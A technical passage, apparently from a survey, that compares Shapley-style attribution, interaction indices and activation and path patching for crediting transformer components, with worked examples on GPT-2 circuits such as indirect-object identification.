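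To see why only one rule satisfies the axioms, start with the simplest kind of interaction. The unanimity game for a group T has a score of 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get 0. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal credit. Their credits must sum to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Every score function is a baseline plus a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are the interaction terms m(T). Linearity then leaves just one possibility:

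φ(i) = Σ over all T containing i of m(T) / |T|

Averaging over orders satisfies all four axioms, so it must give this formula. Each component receives its own term in full plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. The Shapley effects of the previous section apply the same rule to variances.

In the opening example, the two redundant parts have single terms of 3 and 3 and a pair term of −3, so each part gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Two attention heads with fixed patterns split the credit for the path P₂₁ equally, so the head in the first layer gets P₁ + P₂₁/2. Each of three interchangeable copies of a part gets 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. A negative name mover can get negative credit, and the credits still add up to the total.

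Among the four small functions, the Shapley value gives each part 1 in the additive one, 1/2 in AND and OR, and 0 in XOR. So it keeps the sign of a component's credit but doesn't distinguish AND from OR. Switching either part of XOR always changes the score, but both parts get 0 because the changes cancel when averaged over the two orders.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value also averages a component's marginal contributions, but gives every set of other components equal weight:

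β(i) = Σ over all T without i of [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

This corresponds to the fair-coin masks of the previous section. Under those masks, the Banzhaf value β(i) of component i is twice its Fourier coefficient c(i), so the variance due to that component alone is β(i)²/4. Its first-order Sobol index is therefore its squared Banzhaf value divided by four times the total variance.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average a component's contribution when each other component is on independently with probability p. The Banzhaf value uses p = 1/2, while the Shapley value averages over all p from 0 to 1. If a network has three interchangeable copies of a component, and any one of them is enough to raise the score by 1, adding a copy helps only when both others are off. Its average contribution is therefore (1 − p)², which gives each copy a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3.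 The three Banzhaf values sum to 3/4, less than the total increase of 1, so they do not divide the total.

In return, the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when an experimenter merges two players into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*). If three heads are all necessary, the score is a unanimity game. Each head then has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and two of them merged have 1/2. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each, but the merged component gets 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the third head's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although the network hasn't changed. Choosing whole layers instead of single heads as the players can therefore change the Shapley shares. No rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and 2-efficiency together, because efficiency and symmetry force the shares of 1/3 and 1/2 in this example.

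### Scores for pairs and larger groups

One way to keep AND and OR apart is to give groups their own scores. The interaction of i and j in the presence of a set T is

Δij(T) = v(T ∪ ij) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T)

This difference equals m(ij) when T is empty, and the interaction in the intact model when T contains everything else. An interaction index scores groups as well as single players, typically by averaging such differences. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, trace the idea to Guillermo Owen, who proposed an average for pairs that other researchers rediscovered twenty years later. Michel Grabisch then extended it to larger groups, which produced the Shapley interaction index.

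To compute it for a pair, fuse i and j into one artificial player, put all the players in a random order, and evaluate Δij at the set of players that come before the fused one. The index is the average over orders. For a group S of any size it equals

I(S) = Σ over all T containing S of m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived the Shapley interaction index from linearity, symmetry, dummy and a recursive axiom. For a pair i and j, the recursive axiom sets the score equal to the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. The index does not satisfy efficiency over the full set of scores, because the single scores are ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the total before any pair scores are added.

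Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal wanted the scores for single players and groups to add up to the total between them. Their Shapley-Taylor index, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduces, requires the user to choose a maximum order k, the size of the largest group that gets a score. A group smaller than k receives exactly its own interaction term m(S). A group of size k also receives part of every larger interaction that contains it:

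I(S) = Σ over all T containing S of m(T) / C(|T|, k), for |S| = k

Each larger interaction is thus divided equally among its subgroups of size k. The index keeps all four axioms and adds a fifth, interaction distribution, under which subgroups of T smaller than k receive no credit in a unanimity game. The index is named after the Taylor series, whose leading terms correspond to the smaller groups and whose remainder corresponds to the groups of size k.

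Tsai and colleagues consider both extra axioms less natural than the original four. Their index, Faith-Shap, replaces them with a requirement that the scores fit v well. It assigns a score E(T) to every group T up to the maximum order and predicts v(S) for each coalition S by adding up the scores of the groups inside S. The scores are chosen to minimize the weighted sum of squared errors in these predictions. With n players, a coalition of size s has weight proportional to 1 / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), and the fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. When the maximum order is one, the solution is the ordinary Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues prove that at higher orders no other index of this least-squares kind satisfies all four axioms.

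A three-player unanimity game, which scores 1 when all three players are present and 0 otherwise, can be solved by hand. With maximum order two, by symmetry, every player gets the same score a and every pair gets the same score b. An exact fit for the full coalition requires 3a + 3b = 1. The fit predicts a for a coalition of one and 2a + b for a coalition of two, but the true score is 0 in both cases. These six coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit minimises a² + (2a + b)². Substituting b = 1/3 − a gives a² + (a + 1/3)², which is smallest when a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

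| Index | Extra condition | Each single | Each pair | Trio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Recursive axiom | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | Interaction distribution | 0 | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | Best fit | −1/6 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, maximum order three | As above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All of these indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy, yet the same pair scores 1/2, 1/3 or 0 depending on the index. When the maximum order is two, the trio's interaction has no score of its own. Shapley-Taylor divides it among the pairs, while Faith-Shap gives the pairs scores that add up to more than the total and offsets the excess with negative scores for individual pathways. When the maximum order is three, the trio has its own score, and both indices reproduce the interaction terms exactly.

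The negative scores trouble some people. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 otherwise. They expect each feature to get 1 for its own effect and the three pairs to share c, which is what Shapley-Taylor gives. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. To make those scores add up to the total, one can subtract half of each pair score from the Shapley value of each member. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists a more general form of this correction as n-Shapley values. The feature's own effect then becomes 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 − c/6. Faith-Shap produces the same numbers on this function, so the complaint applies to it too.

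Tsai and colleagues reply with an example that favours the better fit. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses p units through friction, so a group of size s ≥ 2 earns s − p·s(s − 1)/2. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the formula. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone earns nothing, so it must give each pair +0.1 to reach the total, which makes friction look like synergy. With p = 0.2, the whole group earns exactly 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, even though groups of two to ten people earn more than 0.

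Faith-Shap does not always give the more sensible answer. In a majority vote among three players, any two are enough to score 1. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find odd. Faith-Shap's least-squares fit also gives every pair 0, and it gives each player 1/3, so it treats the vote as a sum of individual contributions with no interaction. Shapley-Taylor gives each player 0 and each pair 1/3. Shapley-Taylor measures what small groups do unaided, while Faith-Shap gives scores that predict the values of coalitions of every size fairly well.

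These differences matter less when a strong effect involves two parts. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT on film reviews, with words as the players. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never" and "forgot" scored 0.818 towards a positive prediction, which is plausible because the two words are favourable when combined.

### Credit on edges

All of these rules treat the players as an unordered set, but components in a network pass information to one another. In a chain where every step is necessary, the Shapley value divides the credit among the steps, so counting another intermediate head as a player reduces the share of each of the others. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) avoids this by assigning credit to edges.

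The method was designed for the inputs of a predictive model, given a causal graph of how those inputs affect each other. It aims to explain the change in the model's output from a background example, which serves as the corrupted input, to the real example. Each edge acts as a channel that transmits its source's current value once it opens. Until then, the component at the far end keeps using the source's value from the background example.

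A boundary is a cut through the graph with all the starting nodes on one side and the output on the other. Efficiency now requires the credits of the edges that cross each boundary to sum to the whole change in output. A new axiom, boundary consistency, requires an edge that crosses two boundaries to get the same credit under both. Otherwise, adding detail to one part of the graph could change the credit in another part. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg prove that only one rule satisfies efficiency, boundary consistency, linearity and dummy when all permitted orders of transmission count equally.

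The calculation follows a depth-first search:

1. Choose a random order for the outgoing edges of each node.
2. Send the first message along its path all the way to the output, updating each node on the way.
3. Credit the resulting change in output to every edge on that path.
4. Return to the most recent node with an unused edge and continue until every path has had its turn.
5. Average the credits over all the orders.

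The credit entering an intermediate node always equals the credit leaving it. In a chain from A through B to the output with a total effect of 1, both edges get 1. This does not count the effect twice, because no boundary crosses both edges. Adding another link to the chain leaves the existing credits unchanged.

Shapley Flow treats redundant edges differently because they run in parallel. Suppose the output is X₁ OR X₂, with both inputs 1 in the real example and 0 in the background. Removing one edge at a time would give both edges 0 credit, as with the redundant parts of the opening example. Shapley Flow instead starts from the background state and opens the edges one at a time. The first edge raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each edge comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 of the credit.

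The edge credits also reconcile two older methods that give conflicting results. In one of the paper's examples, the season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, both of which affect whether the pavement is wet. A model predicts slipperiness directly from the sprinkler and the wet pavement. The method that changes each input independently gives the season no credit, while the one that follows the causal order gives it all the credit. The edge credits show both the season's indirect influence and the direct influence of the inputs the model uses.

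In a test on linear models, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg recovered the direct and indirect effects without error in both a synthetic dataset and a nutrition survey. Changing inputs independently also gave exact direct effects, but its estimates of indirect effects in the survey had a mean absolute error of 0.8. The test confirms that the credits go to the right edges, but it provides little evidence about interactions, because the order of transmission makes no difference in a linear model.

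The method needs a known graph, which is a serious requirement for medical data, but a transformer's architecture supplies one. The harder problem is the number of paths, which in GPT-2 small is 13¹², or about 23 trillion, even without the MLP layers, if each path passes through at most one of the twelve heads in each of the twelve layers. A single depth-first ordering visits every path, so applying the method directly would require a much coarser graph.

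### A game inside one attention head

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) treats the queries, keys and values of each attention head as three players in a game. The head multiplies its values by an attention pattern that depends on the queries and keys, so its output is not a simple sum of a share from each input. Each input comes from either the clean prompt or the corrupted one, which gives only eight combinations per head and makes the game easy to solve exactly.

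To score a combination, they need a direction in the model's internal space that separates the right answer from the wrong one. They run each answer token through the model on its own and subtract one final-layer vector from the other. The score S is how far the head's output moves along this direction. The query's Shapley value is then

φ(Q) = ⅓[S(Q) − S(∅)] + ⅙[S(QK) − S(K)] + ⅙[S(QV) − S(V)] + ⅓[S(QKV) − S(KV)]

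The formulas for the key and value are analogous, and the three shares sum to S(QKV) − S(∅).

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the name movers got most of their credit from their queries, and the S-inhibition heads got most of theirs from their keys. The name mover result agrees with the earlier account of the circuit, because the name movers' queries come from the end of the sentence, where the S-inhibition heads write.

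Saurez and colleagues also use the shares to score edges. For an edge from an earlier component to a head, they estimate what fraction of the head's query, key and value signals the earlier component supplies. They weight these fractions by the three Shapley values and multiply the result by the head's importance. To test the resulting circuits, they measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the full model's performance, with a distance of 0 meaning a perfect match. They compared their method with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of edges from gradients, and with EAP-IG, a refined version.

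| Model, indirect object task | Circuit Fingerprints | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The method comes close to EAP on the three larger models without using gradients, though EAP-IG does better on all four. The scores depend on the whole procedure, so they don't show whether Shapley weights work better than, say, giving the query, key and value a third each.

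The method also covers only the last token and leaves out layer normalisation. This probably explains why Saurez and colleagues find negative total contributions for the previous-token and duplicate-token heads and group them with the negative name movers. The first two kinds of head support the right answer, but they act at earlier tokens. The split between query, key and value is therefore most believable for heads that act at the end of the sentence.

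### Objections to the axioms

The most common complaint about equal splitting is that it is only a convention. If one head writes a signal and a later head reads it, both are necessary, and nothing in the coalition scores favors half each over another division. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the credits still add up to the total when some restoration orders count more than others. For example, always restoring heads in layer order gives all of P₂₁ to the later head, because the earlier head has already been restored when the later one is added.

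Defenders answer that preferring one order is at least as arbitrary. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, average over all orders for this reason. This is a good answer when only the coalition scores are known. In a transformer, we also know which head comes first, and a researcher with a specific question about the later head may have good reason to use that order. Equal shares are best read as a neutral default, not as evidence that two heads do equal work.

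Linearity looks like a technical convenience, and some people doubt that credit for one behaviour should be related to credit for another. The axiom can be dropped if each player's credit depends only on its own marginal contributions, because efficiency and symmetry are then enough to give the Shapley value. Neyman (1989) also proved, in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, that the axioms need only apply to a single game, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these. A researcher who studies one behaviour therefore doesn't have to take a position on any other.

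Linearity also suits logit differences, since the credit for the difference is the credit for one logit minus the credit for the other. But the shares can change when the score is rescaled nonlinearly. Suppose one head adds 2 points to a logit difference that starts at 0 and another adds 6. Their shares are 25% and 75%. If the score is instead the probability of the right name over the wrong one, their shares are about 38% and 62%, because whichever head is added second has less room to raise the probability. The axioms apply equally well to both scores, so they give no basis for choosing which one to explain.

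Efficiency is harder to defend as a requirement for explanations. Tsai and colleagues point out that n individual scores generally can't match all 2ⁿ coalition scores, and efficiency guarantees a match only for the full coalition, measured from the baseline. Two heads get 1/2 each whether they form an AND or an OR, but ablating one head in the intact model lowers the output by 1 in the AND and doesn't change it in the OR. So a Shapley value is a poor guide to the effect of removing a head, which is often what an interpretability researcher wants to know.

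Unlike one-at-a-time ablation, an efficient rule can't leave the effect of a redundant group unassigned. Raising the maximum order can also distinguish AND from OR. At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives the AND single scores of 0 and a pair score of 1, while the OR gets single scores of 1 and a pair score of −1. But a higher order makes the explanation longer. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit require 351 scores at order two and 2,951 at order three. Fumagalli and colleagues note that these families of indices run from the Shapley value at order one to the full list of interaction terms at order n, where nothing remains to divide.

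Credits also depend on how finely the researcher describes the system. Janzing and colleagues show this for a chain of causes X → Y → Z in which each variable adds its own noise. Leaving Y out can change X's share because the average then covers fewer combinations of background conditions, even though X affects Z exactly as before. They conclude that several notions of causal influence justifiably coexist, since each makes a different idea of influence precise. Boundary consistency removes this problem for edges in a known graph, but the component-level indices still have it.

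A further objection to interaction indices is that the four original axioms no longer determine a unique rule once groups have scores. Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition on partnerships, which are groups whose members contribute only when all are present. Such a group behaves like a single player, so the index should treat it like one. This condition makes the Shapley interaction index easier to justify, but Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also have reasonable justifications.

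A pair score therefore means little unless it is reported with its index and maximum order. For example, in arguing against signed pair scores, Aghilar and colleagues state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair 0 in a three-way XOR. Under their squared loss, that system is half of the three-player unanimity game. The zeros are correct at maximum order three, but at order two each pair would get 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 under Faith-Shap.

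## The third view: change one path and measure what follows

Shapley values and related methods average the results of interventions into shares. Many interpretability researchers prefer to skip the averaging and define a component's credit as its causal effect, which they measure by altering the component, leaving the rest alone, and recording how far the score moves. Unlike a Shapley value, a causal effect is a difference between two runs that anyone can repeat, and it shows what would happen if the component behaved differently. It also gives no credit to a head whose signal no later component uses, whereas variance shares over natural prompts wrongly credited such heads.

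The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to estimate how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. In a network, the treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the outcome is the score, and the intermediate variables are components. Holding the other components fixed is the hard part, because they can keep their values from either prompt.

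The basic experiment, activation patching, copies a component's activation from one run into another. A component's noising effect is the loss in score from corrupting it in an otherwise clean run, and its denoising effect is the gain in score from restoring it in an otherwise corrupted run. *Attribution Patching* applies denoising to the indirect object task, using a clean prompt in which John gives the bag and a corrupted one in which Mary does. Nanda copied the clean residual stream into the corrupted run, one layer and one token at a time. This restored the right answer at the giver's name in the early layers and at the last token in the late layers, with the change around layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads. Nanda cautions that this traces where the information about the giver travels, not what the model computes from it.

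Changing a component also changes what later components compute from it, so the measured effect includes paths of every length. Path patching isolates the effect of a single path.

### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to find their circuit. It needs a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, such as the query of a later head or the final residual stream.

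1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Start a new run on the clean prompt. Give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other head at its clean output.
3. Let the MLP layers and the layer normalisation recompute, and record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the recorded value in the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.
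5. Compare the score with that of the intact model, and average the difference over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through another head. The MLP layers are not held fixed, so a "direct" effect here includes any effect that passes through the MLPs between sender and receiver. Freezing the MLPs too would measure a narrower effect, and neither choice is more correct.

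Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. When the final stream was the receiver, the largest drops came from the three name movers. The researchers then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Much further back, they used the keys of the induction heads to find the previous-token heads.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their trick is to write out the network's formula in full and give each occurrence of the input its own label. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to what it read:

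G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

With labels, this becomes

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each label now stands for one path from input to output. We test the path through both layers by setting x₃ to its corrupted value and leaving the other three clean.

For example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ square it, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Corrupting x₃ alone lowers it by 8, and corrupting x₂ alone lowers it by 5, but corrupting both lowers it by only 9. The interaction between the two paths is 8 + 5 − 9 = 4. Although path patching separates the paths, they still interact because f₁ squares the sum of their contributions.

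Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use this to test claims that only certain paths matter. They corrupt every other path and compare the average change in the output with the change from corrupting everything. They tested the standard account of induction heads in a small model with two attention layers. In that account, the induction head gets its query and value straight from the tokens, and its key from a previous-token head. The account scored 28.2%, where 0% is as bad as assuming that the induction heads do nothing and 100% is a perfect match. Allowing all the first-layer heads to contribute what they read from the same few tokens raised the score to 48.6%. An explanation can therefore be broadly right and still leave out most of what the heads respond to.

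### Direct and mediated effects

Suppose component A carries a signal, component B copies it, and component C produces the score. A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives three ways to wire C, with the points lost under each corruption.

| Wiring | All of A's output | B's output | Path A→C only | Path A→B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: C = 3B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
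| Helper: C = A + 2B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gate: C = 3 · A · B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Corrupting A causes a 3-point drop in every row, and the relay and the gate still look the same after corrupting B. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that boosts a signal travelling past it. Path patching can, because A has a direct effect in the gate but not in the relay.

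In the helper, the direct effect of 1 and the mediated effect of 2 add up to the total of 3. In the gate, the two effects add up to 6, because both paths are necessary and corrupting either one removes all 3 points.

### Pruning edges by their scores

Choosing senders and receivers by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the network's graph, substituting the corrupted value on one edge at a time. According to Barez and colleagues, it removes the edge if the score changes by less than a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that feed it. The circuit consists of the edges that remain.

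One test was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges and recovered all five component types in the previously known circuit.

Interactions affect which edges survive, because earlier deletions stay in force while the algorithm tests later edges. In the opening example, parts A and B are redundant, so removing A's edge doesn't change the score and the algorithm drops it. B is then the only source of the score. Removing its edge would lose all 3 points, so the algorithm keeps it. If the algorithm had visited B first, the circuit would contain A instead. Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to the pruning order and the threshold among ACDC's limitations. A surviving edge mattered given the edges that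 were left when the algorithm tested it, but a deleted edge may still contribute to the score in the intact model.

### Gradients in place of runs

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Nanda proposed a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the score

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass computes it for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to cover the whole model. Nanda estimated that, for the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching every head at every position.

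The estimate treats the score as a linear function of the activations, so it is fairly accurate for small changes, such as to one head's output, and poor for large ones, such as to the whole residual stream. The estimates for the heads in a layer add up to the estimate for that layer, but estimates don't add up across layers, because a later head's output already depends on the earlier ones. Each estimate also holds everything else fixed, so the method is poorly suited to studying how several patches combine.

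*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the idea to edges in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, usually with the gradient from the clean run. The estimates can be rough. On a task about completing Python documentation, they accounted for only about 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. EAP still recovered circuits better than ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to the ranking of edges mattering more than their exact scores.

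EAP fails more seriously when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is 2x up to a maximum of 1, and x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting x lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at the clean value is 0, so EAP estimates no effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the estimate is small where the score is flat, however much the activation matters. This happens to every edge at once when the metric is the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the clean ones. That divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient is zero.

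*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) deals with this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique for crediting inputs. Its method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend and averages the results. In the example above, the gradient is 2 for half the range and 0 for the other half, so the average is 1, which is correct. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out that taking each blend at the middle of its interval instead of the end makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation.

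One can also blend activations inside the network, one layer at a time. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared this with blending the inputs by measuring how well the resulting circuits preserved the model's performance. Blending the inputs scored higher in nine of eleven combinations of model and task, tied in one and scored lower in one. Both versions need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this whole family of methods does too.

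### How noising and denoising are related

Researchers mostly use noising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the result includes more than the effect that passes through the component alone, although researchers often read it as only that effect.

Take a component M in some layer. Its bypass, B, is everything else that reaches the later layers from that point. For an attention head, the bypass is the incoming residual stream plus the outputs of the other heads in the layer. For an MLP layer, it is the stream that the layer reads. The later layers receive only the sum of M and B, so four runs cover every combination:

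- v(MB) is the score of the clean run.
- v(B) is the score of the clean run with M corrupted.
- v(M) is the score of the corrupted run with M restored.
- v(∅) is the score of the corrupted run.

The two patching effects are then

noising effect = v(MB) − v(B)

denoising effect = v(M) − v(∅)

and subtracting one from the other gives

noising effect − denoising effect = v(MB) − v(M) − v(B) + v(∅)

The right-hand side, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call INT, is the interaction term from the first section, with the whole bypass as the second player. So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the component's interaction with the bypass. Only the denoising effect fits the usual interpretation, because it keeps the bypass at its corrupted values throughout.

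Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE), but Judea Pearl, who proposed the natural indirect effect in 2001, defined it as what they call the PIE.

A large denoising effect shows that a component carries enough information to restore the answer, but earlier components may have done most of the computing. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, because the answer depends on all of them. Of these, denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone does nothing while "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron works because its clean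 activation already reflects the head's output.

#### How large the interaction can be

Let δM be the change in the component's output when the prompt switches from corrupted to clean, and δB the change in the bypass. Let Ψ be the score as a function of the stream that the two add up to. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δM and δB. The denoising effect is the change in Ψ along one δM side, and the noising effect is the change along the opposite side. Writing each as an integral, and then writing their difference as a second integral in the direction of δB, gives

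INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · (the greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

This holds in the squaring example. The two paths moved the input of f₁ by 2 and by 1, and the second derivative of a square is 2, so the interaction is 2 · 2 · 1 = 4.

INT is therefore zero if switching prompts leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively. It is small when the prompts are nearly alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why an early study of gender bias found almost equal noising and denoising effects after changing a single pronoun. With less similar prompts, the two effects can rank the same heads quite differently. The researchers also moved the patched activation of six heads in the indirect object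 circuit gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The result also casts doubt on some test beds for these methods. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the true circuit in advance. It stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and most operations read only the variables they need. In 99 of 129 Tracr models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any input they tried. A patching method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

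#### Ablating several components at once

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then ablate them in groups. Let D(C) be the loss in score from corrupting a whole set C in the clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

D(C) = Σ over M in C of D(M) + Σ over T ⊆ C with |T| ≥ 2 of xINT(T)

Each D(M) is an ordinary noising effect. For a pair, the cross-component interaction is

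xINT(ij) = D(ij) − D(i) − D(j)

and for a larger group, xINT is the part of the joint damage that its members and smaller subgroups don't account for. The theorem is the subset formula of the first section applied to damages instead of scores. The proof works in the same way: when one adds up all the terms, every group smaller than C appears with alternating signs and cancels out. Splitting each noising effect in turn gives the full expansion, in which the joint damage is the sum of the denoising effects, the INT terms and the xINT terms.

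INT and xINT have opposite meanings for pairs. A positive INT is synergy, in line with the convention used here. But the interaction between two components in the intact model is D(i) + D(j) − D(ij), which is xINT with its sign reversed, so a positive xINT for a pair means redundancy and a negative one means synergy. (For trios the signs agree again, and they go on alternating with the size of the group.)

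The early MLP layers in the Greater-Than task show both cases. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, so xINT is +0.216 and the two layers are partly redundant. For MLP 0 and MLP 1, xINT is −0.286. MLP 1 relies on the output of MLP 0, so replacing MLP 1 lowers the score less when MLP 0 has already been replaced.

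Scores for single components don't show any of these cross terms. For example, if a network has three interchangeable copies of a part, each copy's individual score is 0, and the entire loss from corrupting all three appears in the three-way term.

### Patching as a two-player game

The four runs above are also the four coalitions of a game between M and its bypass. If M joins first, its contribution is v(M) − v(∅), the denoising effect. If it joins last, its contribution is v(MB) − v(B), the noising effect. There are only two orders, so M's Shapley value in this game is the mean of the two. The small functions of the first section give these values, with M as one input and the bypass as the other:

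| Function | Denoising (joins first) | Noising (joins last) | Interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

AND and OR have the same Shapley value, but their two patching effects are reversed. Reporting both effects also gives the interaction, which is the difference between them.

However, averaging the two effects for every head does not give the Shapley values of the full game. Each average comes from a separate game between one head and its bypass, and the bypasses overlap. If three interchangeable copies of a head are in the same layer, each has a denoising effect of 1 and a noising effect of 0, so each average is 1/2 and the averages sum to 3/2. The true total is 1, so the Shapley value of each copy is 1/3.

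Patching effects satisfy the symmetry, dummy and linearity axioms of the Shapley value, although an effect of 0 doesn't prove that a component adds nothing, since it may have a perfect backup. They don't satisfy efficiency, which requires the effects to sum to the total. In an AND, the total is 1, but the two noising effects sum to 2 and the two denoising effects to 0. In an OR, these sums are reversed. Adding the noising effect of M to the denoising effect of its bypass gives the correct total, but this amounts to choosing an order in which M joins last. Defenders of the causal view can reply that effects were never meant to be shares. If a circuit needs both of its parts, losing either one removes the whole behaviour, and a rule that makes the two numbers sum to 1 hides that fact. This reply is sound, but it rules out statements such as "this head accounts for 30% of the behaviour", which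 need shares.

The game also shows what EAP-IG measures. Suppose the score is M × B, and M and B both go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. The gradient with respect to M is B, so the estimate for M is 1 at the clean run, which is the noising effect, and 0 at the corrupted run, which is the denoising effect. EAP-IG blends the prompts, which moves M and B together. If both increase in proportion to the blend, the average gradient is 1/2, which is the Shapley value. Blending the prompts corrects for flat spots in the score, but it also shifts the estimate from the noising effect towards an equal split. Blending only M's activation, with the bypass held at its clean value, would give the noising effect exactly.

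### Attribution graphs

The AI company Anthropic has instead altered the model so that the credits add up. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP layers with a trained substitute built from features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "in an acronym". For a given prompt, they add correction terms so that the substitute reproduces the original model's activations exactly. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values the original model computed.

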